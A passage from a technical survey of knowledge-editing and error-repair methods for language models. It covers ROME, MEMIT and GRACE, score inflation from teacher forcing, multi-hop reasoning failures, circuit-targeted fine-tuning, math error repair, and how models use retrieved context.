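If side effects depend more on the size of an edit than on whether the edited neurons store the fact, an engineer might do better to look for neurons that are rarely active. Oskin (2026) tested something like this in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, using models designed to be easy to interpret. Many of the models' MLP units combine two detectors, each with a value between 0 and 1, into "A and B" or "A and not B". Training pushes each detector to be clearly on or clearly off, and to be off most of the time.

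Oskin edited one unit at a time to make it promote a chosen word, and adjusted each edit until it had the same effect where the unit was active. He measured how much the model's predictions changed where the unit was inactive. Across 294 units, edits to units that were more clearly on or off caused less change, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The median change was about 370 times smaller for the clearest units than for the vaguest. Edits to units that were active less often also caused less change.

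Units whose output the logit lens could translate into a recognizable word tended to cause more unwanted change (a correlation of +0.48). A person choosing where to edit would naturally pick a unit with an obvious meaning, but in these models that would have been a poor guide.

The benefit of sparse activity follows partly from how the experiment works. An edit to a unit's output weights has an effect in proportion to the unit's activation, so it has no effect where the activation is zero. In the deeper layers, edits leaked 52 to 184 times less than in an ordinary transformer, but the two kinds of model differed by a factor of only about 1.4 when Oskin counted all positions, including those where the unit was active. The evidence also comes from models with 125 million parameters, each trained once. Still, measuring how often a unit is active is much easier than working out which fact it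 stores, and it may be a better guide to an edit's side effects.

### Why an old answer comes back

An internal diagnosis can also help explain why an edit failed. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied what they call superficial editing. In their example, an editor changes a model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but it goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

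Xie and colleagues put three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, repetitions of the old answer, or a question like the one about Biden. After ROME edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old answer returned in 55% of cases with the Wikipedia summary, 62% with the repetitions and 38% with the question. Newer editing methods did no better with the Wikipedia summary, at 70% for PMET and 73% for AlphaEdit. The researchers selected cases that showed the problem, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in general.

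To find the cause, they patched states from the run with the added text into a run without it. Patching early-layer states at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely, but it still ranked above the old one. Patching later-layer states at the prompt's last token made the old answer rank above the new one. The logit lens pointed to a few attention heads in those later layers that were adding the old answer.

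Xie and colleagues then switched these heads off. In the ROME-edited Llama model, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, but the new answer's rose only from 16% to 21%. Results were similar across three models and two editing methods, and the old answer remained more likely than the new one in all six cases. The heads therefore explain part of the failure, but switching them off doesn't fix it.

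It is also unclear whether these heads recalled the old answer from the weights or copied it from the prompt. All three kinds of added text contain that answer, and switching the heads off would help in either case. A good control would put a third name in the added text and check whether the model gives that name. If the heads are recalling an old fact, the editor needs to change more weights, but if they are copying a name, the problem is how the model uses its prompt, and the edit may have been fine. Xie and colleagues suggest changing the later attention layers or steering their output.

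### Errors that models really make

Most of these experiments, like those of Hase and colleagues, replace a true answer with a false one instead of repairing an error. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that even tests that use true answers as the edit targets often include questions the model can already answer. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B scored between 37% and 61% on three common test sets.

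HalluEditBench contains only questions that a model got wrong, so accuracy before editing is zero. Three models each made more than 12,000 errors on questions based on Wikidata, and the tests use a sample of about 2,000 per model. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored close to 100% on the older test sets but corrected only about 60% of these errors on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's scores fell similarly.

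The two methods that corrected the most errors don't change the model's original weights. In-context editing puts the right fact in the prompt, much like RAG with a search that always succeeds. GRACE stores corrections outside the model and applies one when a question closely matches it. ROME and MEMIT generally did worse than both, and worse than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

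The two leading methods, GRACE and in-context editing, each had a serious weakness. GRACE made the models worse at rephrased, reversed and multiple-choice questions than they were without editing. Only in-context editing clearly improved answers to such questions, but the models often gave up the corrected answer when a user insisted it was wrong. After ROME and MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B mostly kept the new answer through ten rounds of such objections. However, most methods that change weights also altered more than 60% of these models' answers to other questions about the same subject, and the corrected facts rarely helped with questions that need several steps.

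The unedited models could already answer some of the rephrased questions, so some of the errors were probably recall failures. Huang and colleagues did not separate these from errors caused by missing facts, so their results don't show whether weight edits work better on one type than on the other.

### How teacher forcing inflates scores

The way researchers score edits can also hide failures. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets and tested six editing methods on the questions each model got wrong. When Llama-2-7B-chat answered as it would for a user, the methods corrected 38.5% of its errors on average, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%.

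One reason is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the right answer token by token and asks only for the next one. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the right answer, the usual score is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is right:

score = (1/n) · Σ_i [ top prediction given x, y₁ … y_{i−1} is y_i ]

In real use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, not from the correct ones. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose this name has four tokens and the edited model would begin its answer with "Juan". Teacher forcing marks the first token wrong but then supplies the correct one, the start of "Horacio", from which the model may easily complete the name. If it does, it scores 75%, even though a user would see an answer that begins with "Juan".

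Teacher forcing can't inflate the score of an answer that is right at every token, because free generation would produce the same tokens. But the usual test also stops the model once its answer is as long as the right one, so it misses any errors that follow. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" when asked about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right answer over and over, which is a milder fault.

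Yang and colleagues separated these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. In the table, each column adds one change to those on its left. The first column is the usual test, and the last is close to real use. The judge is another language model that marks the whole answer right or wrong.

| Method | Usual test | Instruction in prompt | Free generation | Judge | Natural ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
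| FT-M | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers ROME's score by about 8 points and MEMIT's by 12. Having the model end its own answers lowers them more, by 23 and 18 points. Without an instruction in the prompt, FT-M still scored 100% in free generation but only 20% once the model ended its own answers. Cutting answers short could probably recover some of these losses, but it requires knowing where the correct part ends.

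GRACE's collapse also helps explain why it ranked first in HalluEditBench but last here. Huang and colleagues measured its success with the same questions they had used for editing. Yang and colleagues added an instruction, and GRACE then often failed to recognize the question.

These results give little reason to prefer methods based on localization. Averaged over the three models in the main test, ROME corrected 61% of errors, MEMIT 59%, and FT-M, which uses no causal tracing, 58%. On rephrased questions, FT-M did best at 55%, compared with 50% for MEMIT and 47% for ROME.

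Repairing many errors in the same model was much harder. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. FT-M still averaged 41%, but it ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts at once, but fewer than 30% of the corrections worked. That is far below Meng and colleagues' result for MEMIT on GPT-J, though the model, questions and scoring all differed.

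## Which fix works when the model has the facts but fails to combine them?

Huang and colleagues found that even after a successful edit, a model often can't use the new fact in a question that takes several steps. Unedited models have the same problem with facts they learned in training. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions that took two to four steps, and also asked about each step separately. In 58% of Llama 3 8B's errors and 34% of GPT-J's, the model had answered every separate question correctly. Supplying facts can't fix these errors, because the model already has the facts it needs.

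### One question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. The team built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that also gives "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is" may associate her directly with the song. When they studied errors, they kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly when asked it separately.

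To find the layer at which Lennon appears, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its internal states in words. They copied a state from the question into a second prompt, which lists short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, x. The copied state replaces x, and the model continues the list by describing what the state encodes. They did this for the states at "Imagine", where the first step ends, and at "is", where the model produces its answer. They also tested when information moves from the first position to the second, partly by blocking attention between them a few layers at a time.

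The table gives the average layer at which each event first occurred in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves from "Imagine" to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, the bridge entity (here, Lennon) becomes readable first, then information moves to the end of the question, and then the final answer appears. When it fails, information moves about four layers before the bridge entity is readable, so what reaches the final word, "is", probably doesn't include Lennon. If that information arrives later, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. Each token passes through the layers only once, so the model can't go back to an earlier layer that does hold it.

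These averages cover only the cases in which the tests detected something. The tests detected the bridge entity in 46% of both right and wrong answers. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

If the bridge entity appears in too late a layer, making it available to earlier layers should help. Back-patching does this by copying the state at one word from a later layer into an earlier one, so the layers in between process it again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the word.

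That supports the account, but Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. They say that back-patching is not yet a practical repair. They also report that it preserved 100% of the answers that were already right, but this only means that for each question at least one pair left the answer intact. It is very weak evidence about how often back-patching would make a right answer wrong.

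They add that step-by-step prompting would be far more effective for anyone who only wants better answers. Their account suggests this is because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text, and the model can look up his wife starting from the first layer.

### Longer questions and a different explanation

Liu and colleagues also used Patchscopes and found the same order of steps in two-step questions, but not in longer ones. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject (layer 5.6). This could not happen if the model worked strictly through the chain.

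They propose that the model recalls likely answers directly from the question's wording while also working through the chain. They suggest that attention in later layers then selects among these candidates. Some of the early answers may be little more than good guesses, since the wording often shows whether the answer is a country, a person or a language.

Liu and colleagues found that when models got a question wrong despite knowing every fact, the entities further along the chain were less readable in early layers, and the final answer often failed to stand out in late ones. The models could name the same entities when asked about them separately. These errors look more like recall failures caused by the long question than lookups that came too late. If so, a second pass through the layers might not help unless it also improves recall. The study did not test any repairs, so it is unclear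 how many of these errors back-patching would fix.

### Facts that models memorize but don't use

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because the researcher knows exactly which facts the model has learned and when. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught each of six models (one to eight billion parameters) 1,000 facts from a biomedical database, then repeated the experiment with academic facts. Before this training, the models could answer only 4% to 6% of questions about such facts.

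The models had to combine facts in two ways. In a chained question, the model needs the answer from one fact to look up the next. For example, the models learned that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then had to say which drug targets the proteins that the embryo expresses. An intersection question asks what two things share, such as which protein carries both Acitretin and Propiolactone. Intersection questions are easier because both memorized facts have the same answer, so recalling either one may be enough.

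The models memorized over 97% of the facts in every case and answered 77% to 98% of the intersection questions, but only 5% to 18% of the chained ones. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing-using gap. Neither larger models nor longer training closed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on chained questions stayed between 8% and 18% whether the team taught it 100 facts or 10,000.

To find out whether the models held the needed information somewhere, they developed self-patching:

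1. Run the chained question and save the states at its first entity, here "embryo", in every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite the entity's state in one layer with the saved state from another layer.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether the answer is now right.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Unlike causal tracing, self-patching works on questions that the model gets wrong. It can also move states to earlier or later layers, whereas back-patching only moves them to earlier ones. With the best pair for each question, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 11% to 54%.

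The team also ran self-patching during training, in runs that taught a model only the facts for one question. In some of these runs, the model eventually learned to answer the chained question without patching. When the model had just memorized the facts, patching with at least one pair of layers already produced the right answer in 73% of these successful runs for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Without patching, the models answered correctly in only 12% and 5% of them. Over the following epochs, patching worked with more and more pairs, until the model no longer needed it. In runs that never succeeded, this increase stopped early.

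Dai and colleagues conclude that the model fails to combine facts because of a routing failure. Fine-tuning puts the new information in early or late layers, which lets the model state each fact, but the information doesn't reach the middle layers, where facts are combined, in a usable form. Training stalls once the model can recite every fact, because there is almost no error left to learn from.

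The patching results only partly fit the account in *Hopping Too Late* that the bridge entity comes too late. The most effective patches went into middle layers from two groups of layers, one late and one early. Moving late states back to the middle fits that account, but moving early states forward does not, because it skips some of the processing and still helps.

### How much of the gain is luck?

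The patched scores above are an upper bound on what an engineer could achieve, because an engineer has to choose the pair of layers before knowing the answer, while Dai and colleagues chose it after seeing which pair gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question had 1,296 pairs to try, 36 of which changed nothing. If each of the other 1,260 had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 47% of questions. The real chances are far from independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar states, so luck surely explains less than 47%. The team did map how often each fixed pair repaired Qwen2.5-3B's errors, but no fixed pair can beat the patched scores, which use the best pair for each question.

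One control inserted the state of an unrelated entity from another question. On chained questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12% to 19%, compared with 50% for self-patching. On intersection questions, it raised the score from 77% to 89%, almost two thirds of the gain from self-patching. So some of the improvement comes from disturbing the model in almost any way and keeping the best result. The control also had fewer chances to produce a correct answer by luck, because it inserted each state only at the layer it came from, which gives 36 attempts instead of 1,296 for a 36-layer model.

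Varying where the patch is applied gives a fairer comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B runs that had never answered the chained question, patching at the entity gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 14% at a random position and 20% at the words for either relation. The team also took the state from the simple question that the model had memorized and inserted it into the chained one. The same pairs of layers tended to work (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that the patch carries the learned fact. The diagnosis therefore looks sound for many of these errors, but how much patching could repair is still uncertain.

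### Step-by-step prompting helps one kind of question

Dai and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models to reason in two steps before answering. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Chained, direct | Chained, step by step | Intersection, direct | Intersection, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 79.3 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 79.8 | 38.7 |
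| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 77.4 | 39.8 |

Step-by-step prompting tripled the 7B model's score on chained questions but halved its score on intersections, so the choice of prompt should depend on the type of question. On an even mix of the two types, the model would get 44.9% right by always answering directly and 39.4% by always reasoning in steps. Using the better prompt for each type would give 58.2%, 13 points more than always answering directly.

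That gain is much larger than the one from classifying errors in Alkiek and colleagues' data, and here the best fix does change with the type. But the types are kinds of question, which an engineer can identify from the wording, without examining the model's internals or even its first answer.

Part of the damage to intersection questions may come from the scoring, which counted any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong. The models had just been trained for 50 epochs to reply with a bare name, so they may sometimes have reasoned correctly but left out the label. If so, a better prompt or a test that accepted unlabeled answers would shrink the gain from sorting, because step-by-step prompting might then suit both kinds of question.

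### Training on the diagnosis

Self-patching needs the right answer to choose its layers, so Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). While the model memorizes single facts, an extra term pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later layer:

loss = answer loss + λ · mean of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

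The mean is over the entity's tokens. The method holds h_late fixed, so training moves the middle state towards the late one, and λ sets how strongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the middle layer is layer 18 and the late one is layer 27. The other models use the same relative depths. Training includes no chained questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With LRSD (λ = 1) |
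|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

LRSD raised accuracy on chained questions by about 95% in relative terms on the Qwen models and about 20% on the LLaMA models. Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons between runs with the same random seed, and the models still memorized about 98% of the facts. But even the best accuracy on chained questions was below 20%. On Qwen2.5-3B, step-by-step prompting added 17 points and LRSD added 9, while on the smaller Qwen model prompting added 5 and LRSD added 8. The two methods could perhaps work together, but the team did not combine them. They tested LRSD only on chained questions, so its effect on intersections is unknown.

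The controls suggest that the diagnosis helped. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity gave no gain, and aligning two late layers gave very little. However, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 helped about as much as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18. This may fit the finding that early states help too, or the method may work mostly by making different layers more alike.

### Edits that must carry into longer answers

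Knowledge editing leaves a similar gap between stating facts and reasoning with them. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used ROME to change facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model stated 62% of the new facts when asked directly but answered only 13% of questions that used them in a chain of two to four steps.

To find out why, they compared the components that GPT-2 Large uses for a single fact with those it uses for a chain. Completing "Crysis 2 → Crytek → English" involved many middle- and late-layer components that weren't involved in completing "Crytek → English" alone. Attention heads that mainly affected the bridge entity (Crytek in this example) had a median layer of 23, and those that mainly affected the final answer had a median layer of 31, although most of the heads with a clear effect influenced both. Editing an MLP block in an early or middle layer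 doesn't change any of these later components.

The method, MCircKE, first looks for the circuit that handles the chain. It takes a prompt about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, and keeps the few thousand connections that contribute most to the difference in the answer. It then applies LoRA only to the modules that these connections join. The only training example is the edited fact.

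MCircKE raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the multi-step questions to 49%, compared with 26% for ordinary LoRA. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of components mattered, using 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large.

| Components trained | Edited fact alone | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole network | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP blocks only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

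This is one of the strongest results in favour of localization. Editing only the circuit scores 28 points higher than editing the whole network on multi-step questions, but only 12 points higher on the edited fact alone, so better memorization can't explain the whole multi-step gain. The comparison with editing random connections is less informative because those edits mostly failed to insert the fact.

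But MCircKE, unlike the other methods, has information about how the test will use the edited fact, because the prompt that identifies the circuit chains together the original facts behind the test question. An engineer who updates a model with a new head of state can't know every question that will depend on that fact. A good test would use one chain of facts to find the circuit and ask about a different chain. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different facts overlap far more than random sets of components would, and they suggest reusing circuits. If one circuit worked for every edit, an engineer could find it once per model, as with Guo and colleagues' lookup blocks.

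Training on multi-step questions also helps. CaKE, a 2025 method by Yao and colleagues, generates these questions from the edited fact and fine-tunes the model on them, without restricting training to a circuit chosen for that fact. On GPT-J, it scored 56% on multi-step questions, close to MCircKE's 59%, but it trailed by more on both GPT-2 models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most recent model in the study, MCircKE scored 46%, ROME 39% and CaKE 35%. MCircKE's lead over ROME was 7 points there, compared with 36 on GPT-2 XL. The Qwen model still stated 88% of the new facts when asked directly, so even the best method left a large gap between recalling facts and combining them. All of these results come from editing one fact at a time.

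### Repairing errors in mathematics

In a word problem, the question supplies the numbers and the model usually knows the arithmetic. In one example, Parker buys a $100 string trimmer and a leaf blower that costs twice as much, both at a 20% discount. The model took $20 off each price, although 20% of $200 is $40. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume that a small set of model components causes such errors and try to find those components.

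The method starts with a model's wrong solutions, in which another model corrects only the faulty steps. A search then looks for rows in the MLP matrices that, when switched off, make the corrected solutions more likely without spoiling answers that were already right. Next, the model generates full solutions with these rows off, and the search favours sets of rows that lead to right answers. Any rows that make no difference are switched back on, and only the rest, about 1.4% of the total, are fine-tuned.

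RESCUE raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on its mathematical repair set from 6.0% to 75.5%, but the team had trained on three quarters of that set. The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems held out from training.

| Repair | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 73% |
| Rows switched off, no training | 84% | 76% |
| LoRA | 88% | 50% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 77% |

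Llama gained only 4 points, and switching the rows off accounted for 3 of them. LoRA reduced Llama's score from 73% to 50%. RESCUE avoids that drop, but the drop may reflect poor training settings more than the lack of a diagnosis. On Qwen, LoRA came within 3 points of RESCUE without a diagnosis.

It is also doubtful that the gain on Qwen comes from repairing mathematical errors. When the team applied RESCUE to medical questions instead, Qwen's score on a medical benchmark rose from 59% to 60%, while its GSM8K score rose from 80% to 86%. Training on medicine therefore produced more than half of the mathematical gain that training on mathematics did. Both kinds of training used concise, corrected solutions, so the model may have learned something general about how to set out an answer.

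For narrower groups of errors, switching off the chosen rows worked well on the original problems but not always on reworded ones. In one group, where Qwen had to track changing quantities, this raised its accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original problems, but only from 17% to 25% on versions rewritten by another model. Llama's rows transferred better, with an average gain of 46 points on reworded problems, compared with 15 for Qwen.

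For each of four groups of errors, the team compared the chosen rows with ten random sets of the same size. Switching off the random rows gave average accuracies of 0% to 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the chosen rows. This shows that the chosen rows affect these errors. But the team never fine-tuned the random rows, so the comparison can't show whether the final repair depends on choosing the right rows.

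In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) first look for the word at which a solution goes wrong. They give the model increasingly long beginnings of a wrong solution and let it finish each one, until adding one more word changes the final answer from right to wrong. In a problem about absent pupils, Gemma-2-9B went wrong when it wrote that six girls were absent "but no" instead of "but the". The team then identifies the attention heads and neurons that favour the better word, and trains only those to prefer it.

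They also trained models on the same words without restricting which components could change. The table gives the gains in percentage points on new versions of the word problems. For LoRA, they used ordinary training on full solutions.

| Model | Chosen components | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
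| OLMo-2-7B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Choosing the decisive word mattered more than choosing which components to train, which made almost no difference. When Prakash and colleagues instead used the first word at which a right and a wrong solution differed, the average gain with unrestricted training fell from 7.5 points to 4.8. Finding the decisive word is a behavioural diagnosis, because it takes only repeated sampling and the right answer. Locating the error in the text of the solution helped more than locating it in the network.

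This seems to conflict with the results for MCircKE, where the choice of components mattered a great deal. The training data may explain the difference. MCircKE trains on a single fact, and only the circuit provides information about how the model will have to use that fact. In the mathematical experiment, each training example already contains the faulty step and its correction, so ordinary training can adjust the relevant weights without anyone selecting components first.

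Restricting training did not clearly protect other abilities either. With the decisive word as the target, scores on four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness moved by at most two points, whether or not the team restricted training. With the cruder target, unrestricted training lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on trivia questions by four points, while restricted training lowered it by less than half a point, so locating the components to train may offer some protection when the target is crude. The test problems used the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so the experiment did not test whether either version repairs unfamiliar kinds of error.

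## Which fix works when the model misuses what is in its prompt?

The word problems in the last section put the numbers a model needs into the prompt. RAG does the same with facts, but the model has to find them in the documents and use them. Suppose a model has a web page about Manchester clubs in its prompt and answers "The Stone Roses" when the correct answer is Oasis. The page may not mention Oasis. It may mention Oasis halfway down a long list, where the model makes little use of it. Or the model may process the name but still give the band it associates with the club from training. A better search would help only if the page lacks the answer.

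Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates such cases by behaviour alone. Xia asks each question with no documents, with only the passages that support the right answer, with the full text, and with the passages that a search system picks. If S is the model's score, then for either of the last two prompts

share recovered = (S with this prompt − S with no documents) / (S with supporting passages only − S with no documents)

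In an invented example, a model scores 20% with no documents, 80% with only the supporting passages and 50% with the full text. The full text gives it half of the improvement that the supporting passages give. If the model had scored 40% with no documents and its other scores were the same, that share would be only a quarter. The share describes groups of questions and can't show what went wrong inside the model on any one of them.

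### When the documents lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a prompt sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. That answer may be false, so the test doesn't require knowing the right one. This makes it one of the few diagnoses an engineer can use while a user is waiting. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test to 115 deliberately hard cases, it agreed with human labels on 93% of them. A cruder method, checking whether the text contains the right answer, agreed on 81%.

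In Musique, a set of multi-step questions, 55.4% of the prompts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Across three datasets, raising the limit on extract length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely changed the share of prompts that did.

Sorting the answers this way showed that insufficient documents cause only some of the errors. Even with sufficient context, models got a fair number of questions wrong, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient context, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Sometimes they already knew the answer, sometimes they supplied a missing step from their weights, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A rule that stops the model from answering whenever the context is insufficient would therefore suppress many right answers.

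Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of right answers among the questions the model answered by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, but it added nothing for Gemma on Musique. They didn't test the fix that follows from their diagnosis, which is to fetch better documents for the insufficient cases.

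Alkiek and colleagues compared textbook passages with instructions written by GPT-5 on the same medical questions. The passages raised the average accuracy of five small models by 3.9 percentage points, and the instructions raised it by 10.6, partly because the instructions contained the deciding fact more often. Even when both texts contained the fact, the models corrected 58% of their wrong answers with the passages and 65% with the instructions. GPT-5 judged that the passages would push a reader towards a wrong option on 22% of questions, compared with 9% for the instructions.

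GPT-5 was judging text it had written itself, which may have made the instructions look better than they were. The instructions also include a procedure and a list of common mistakes, so cleaner text isn't the only possible reason they worked better. Still, over a third of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the instructions contained the fact, and more complete documents can't fix those errors. When the text lacked the fact, adding the passages turned about a third of the models' right answers into wrong ones, and adding the instructions did the same to about a fifth.

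### Heads that copy from the prompt

If the answer is in the prompt, some component has to carry it to the end. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) traced this job to a small set of attention heads. The test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. A head copies a token if it gives that token in the needle its highest attention just as the model writes the same token. If g is the set of tokens that a head copies and k the set of tokens in the needle, its score is

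copying score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

averaged over many tests. Models that developers had trained further, for example for chat or for longer prompts, kept using the same heads as the original model.

This score misses heads that find a relevant passage without copying its words, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. A newer score adds up each head's attention from the question to the document that contains the answer. According to *DySCO* (2026), a method that rescales attention while the model generates text, researchers typically keep the top 1% to 2% of heads by this newer score.

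A model can attend to the right passage and still fail to use it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers that contradict accurate documents or go beyond them. For each attention head in Llama-2-7B-chat, they took the 10% of document tokens that got the most attention and measured how similar their final states were to the state of the word being written. This similarity was higher on average for truthful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Further analysis suggested that the heads had mostly attended to the right text, but that the model then lost the information.

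Sun and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much each MLP block changed the model's prediction. Later blocks changed it more in the false answers, which they read as parametric knowledge overriding the document. But the measure includes any change, whether or not it comes from a stored fact. Its values were also lower when the model knew the right answer, so high values may partly reflect guessing.

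The repair is based on both findings. When a combined score marks the next word as risky, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late MLP blocks. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers as containing fewer false statements than those of the unmodified models, though Sun and colleagues say only that the method helps "to a certain extent". Because the method always makes both changes together, the experiment can't show whether lost context and excessive reliance on memory need different repairs.

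### Where the answer stands in the prompt

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave the best-known position effect its name. The 2023 experiments, as summarized in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), varied where the document with the answer appeared among other documents. Models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, and no model did equally well at every position.

Part of the cause may lie in the architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the same U-shape mathematically for an untrained transformer. Each token can read only earlier ones, so the earliest tokens influence the output along many paths. The last token reaches the output directly through the residual stream, while tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Training can still overcome this, which Chowdhury doesn't dispute.

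Later results are less consistent. *HELMET* (2024) found that, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models mostly favour the text nearest the end, and often favour the middle over the beginning. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules at five positions in a file and detected no effect of position, although it could have missed a small one.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found no significant benefit from moving the best documents to the positions a model uses best. In a controlled test with one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage stood. When models were given the top five passages from a real search system, placing the highest-ranked ones in the model's best positions gave 71.7%, while shuffling them at random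 gave 71.0%. None of the orders tested differed significantly from shuffling in any of four models.

Their explanation is that search systems also rank misleading passages highly. A passage is a hard distractor if it lacks the answer but the model has a more than 80% chance of answering from it, even when told to abstain if the answer is missing. One hard distractor lowered the score by about 6 points, more than the whole effect of position. With the better search systems, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Moving top-ranked passages to a favoured position therefore moves distractors there along with the evidence. Stronger search systems found more relevant passages but also more harmful distractors, so better retrieval can supply missing evidence while making misuse more likely.

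Fine-tuning can target the position effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on long texts in which the answer depends on one or more short segments, to teach it that any position can matter. The paper reports that the model then missed much less information in the middle of its prompt. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), training Vicuna-7B on documents in the order a search system returns them improved accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle, but lowered it when that document came first. When the order of the training documents carried no information about relevance, accuracy in the middle improved without that loss. In this case, explaining how models learn the bias led to a better fix. But Cuconasu and colleagues' results suggest that making accuracy more even across positions may do little for ordinary RAG unless the model also learns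 to resist distractors.

### When the model finds the evidence and still fails

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether finding the evidence is enough for a model to answer correctly. They inserted irrelevant essays between the information for a problem and the question about it. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the information and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

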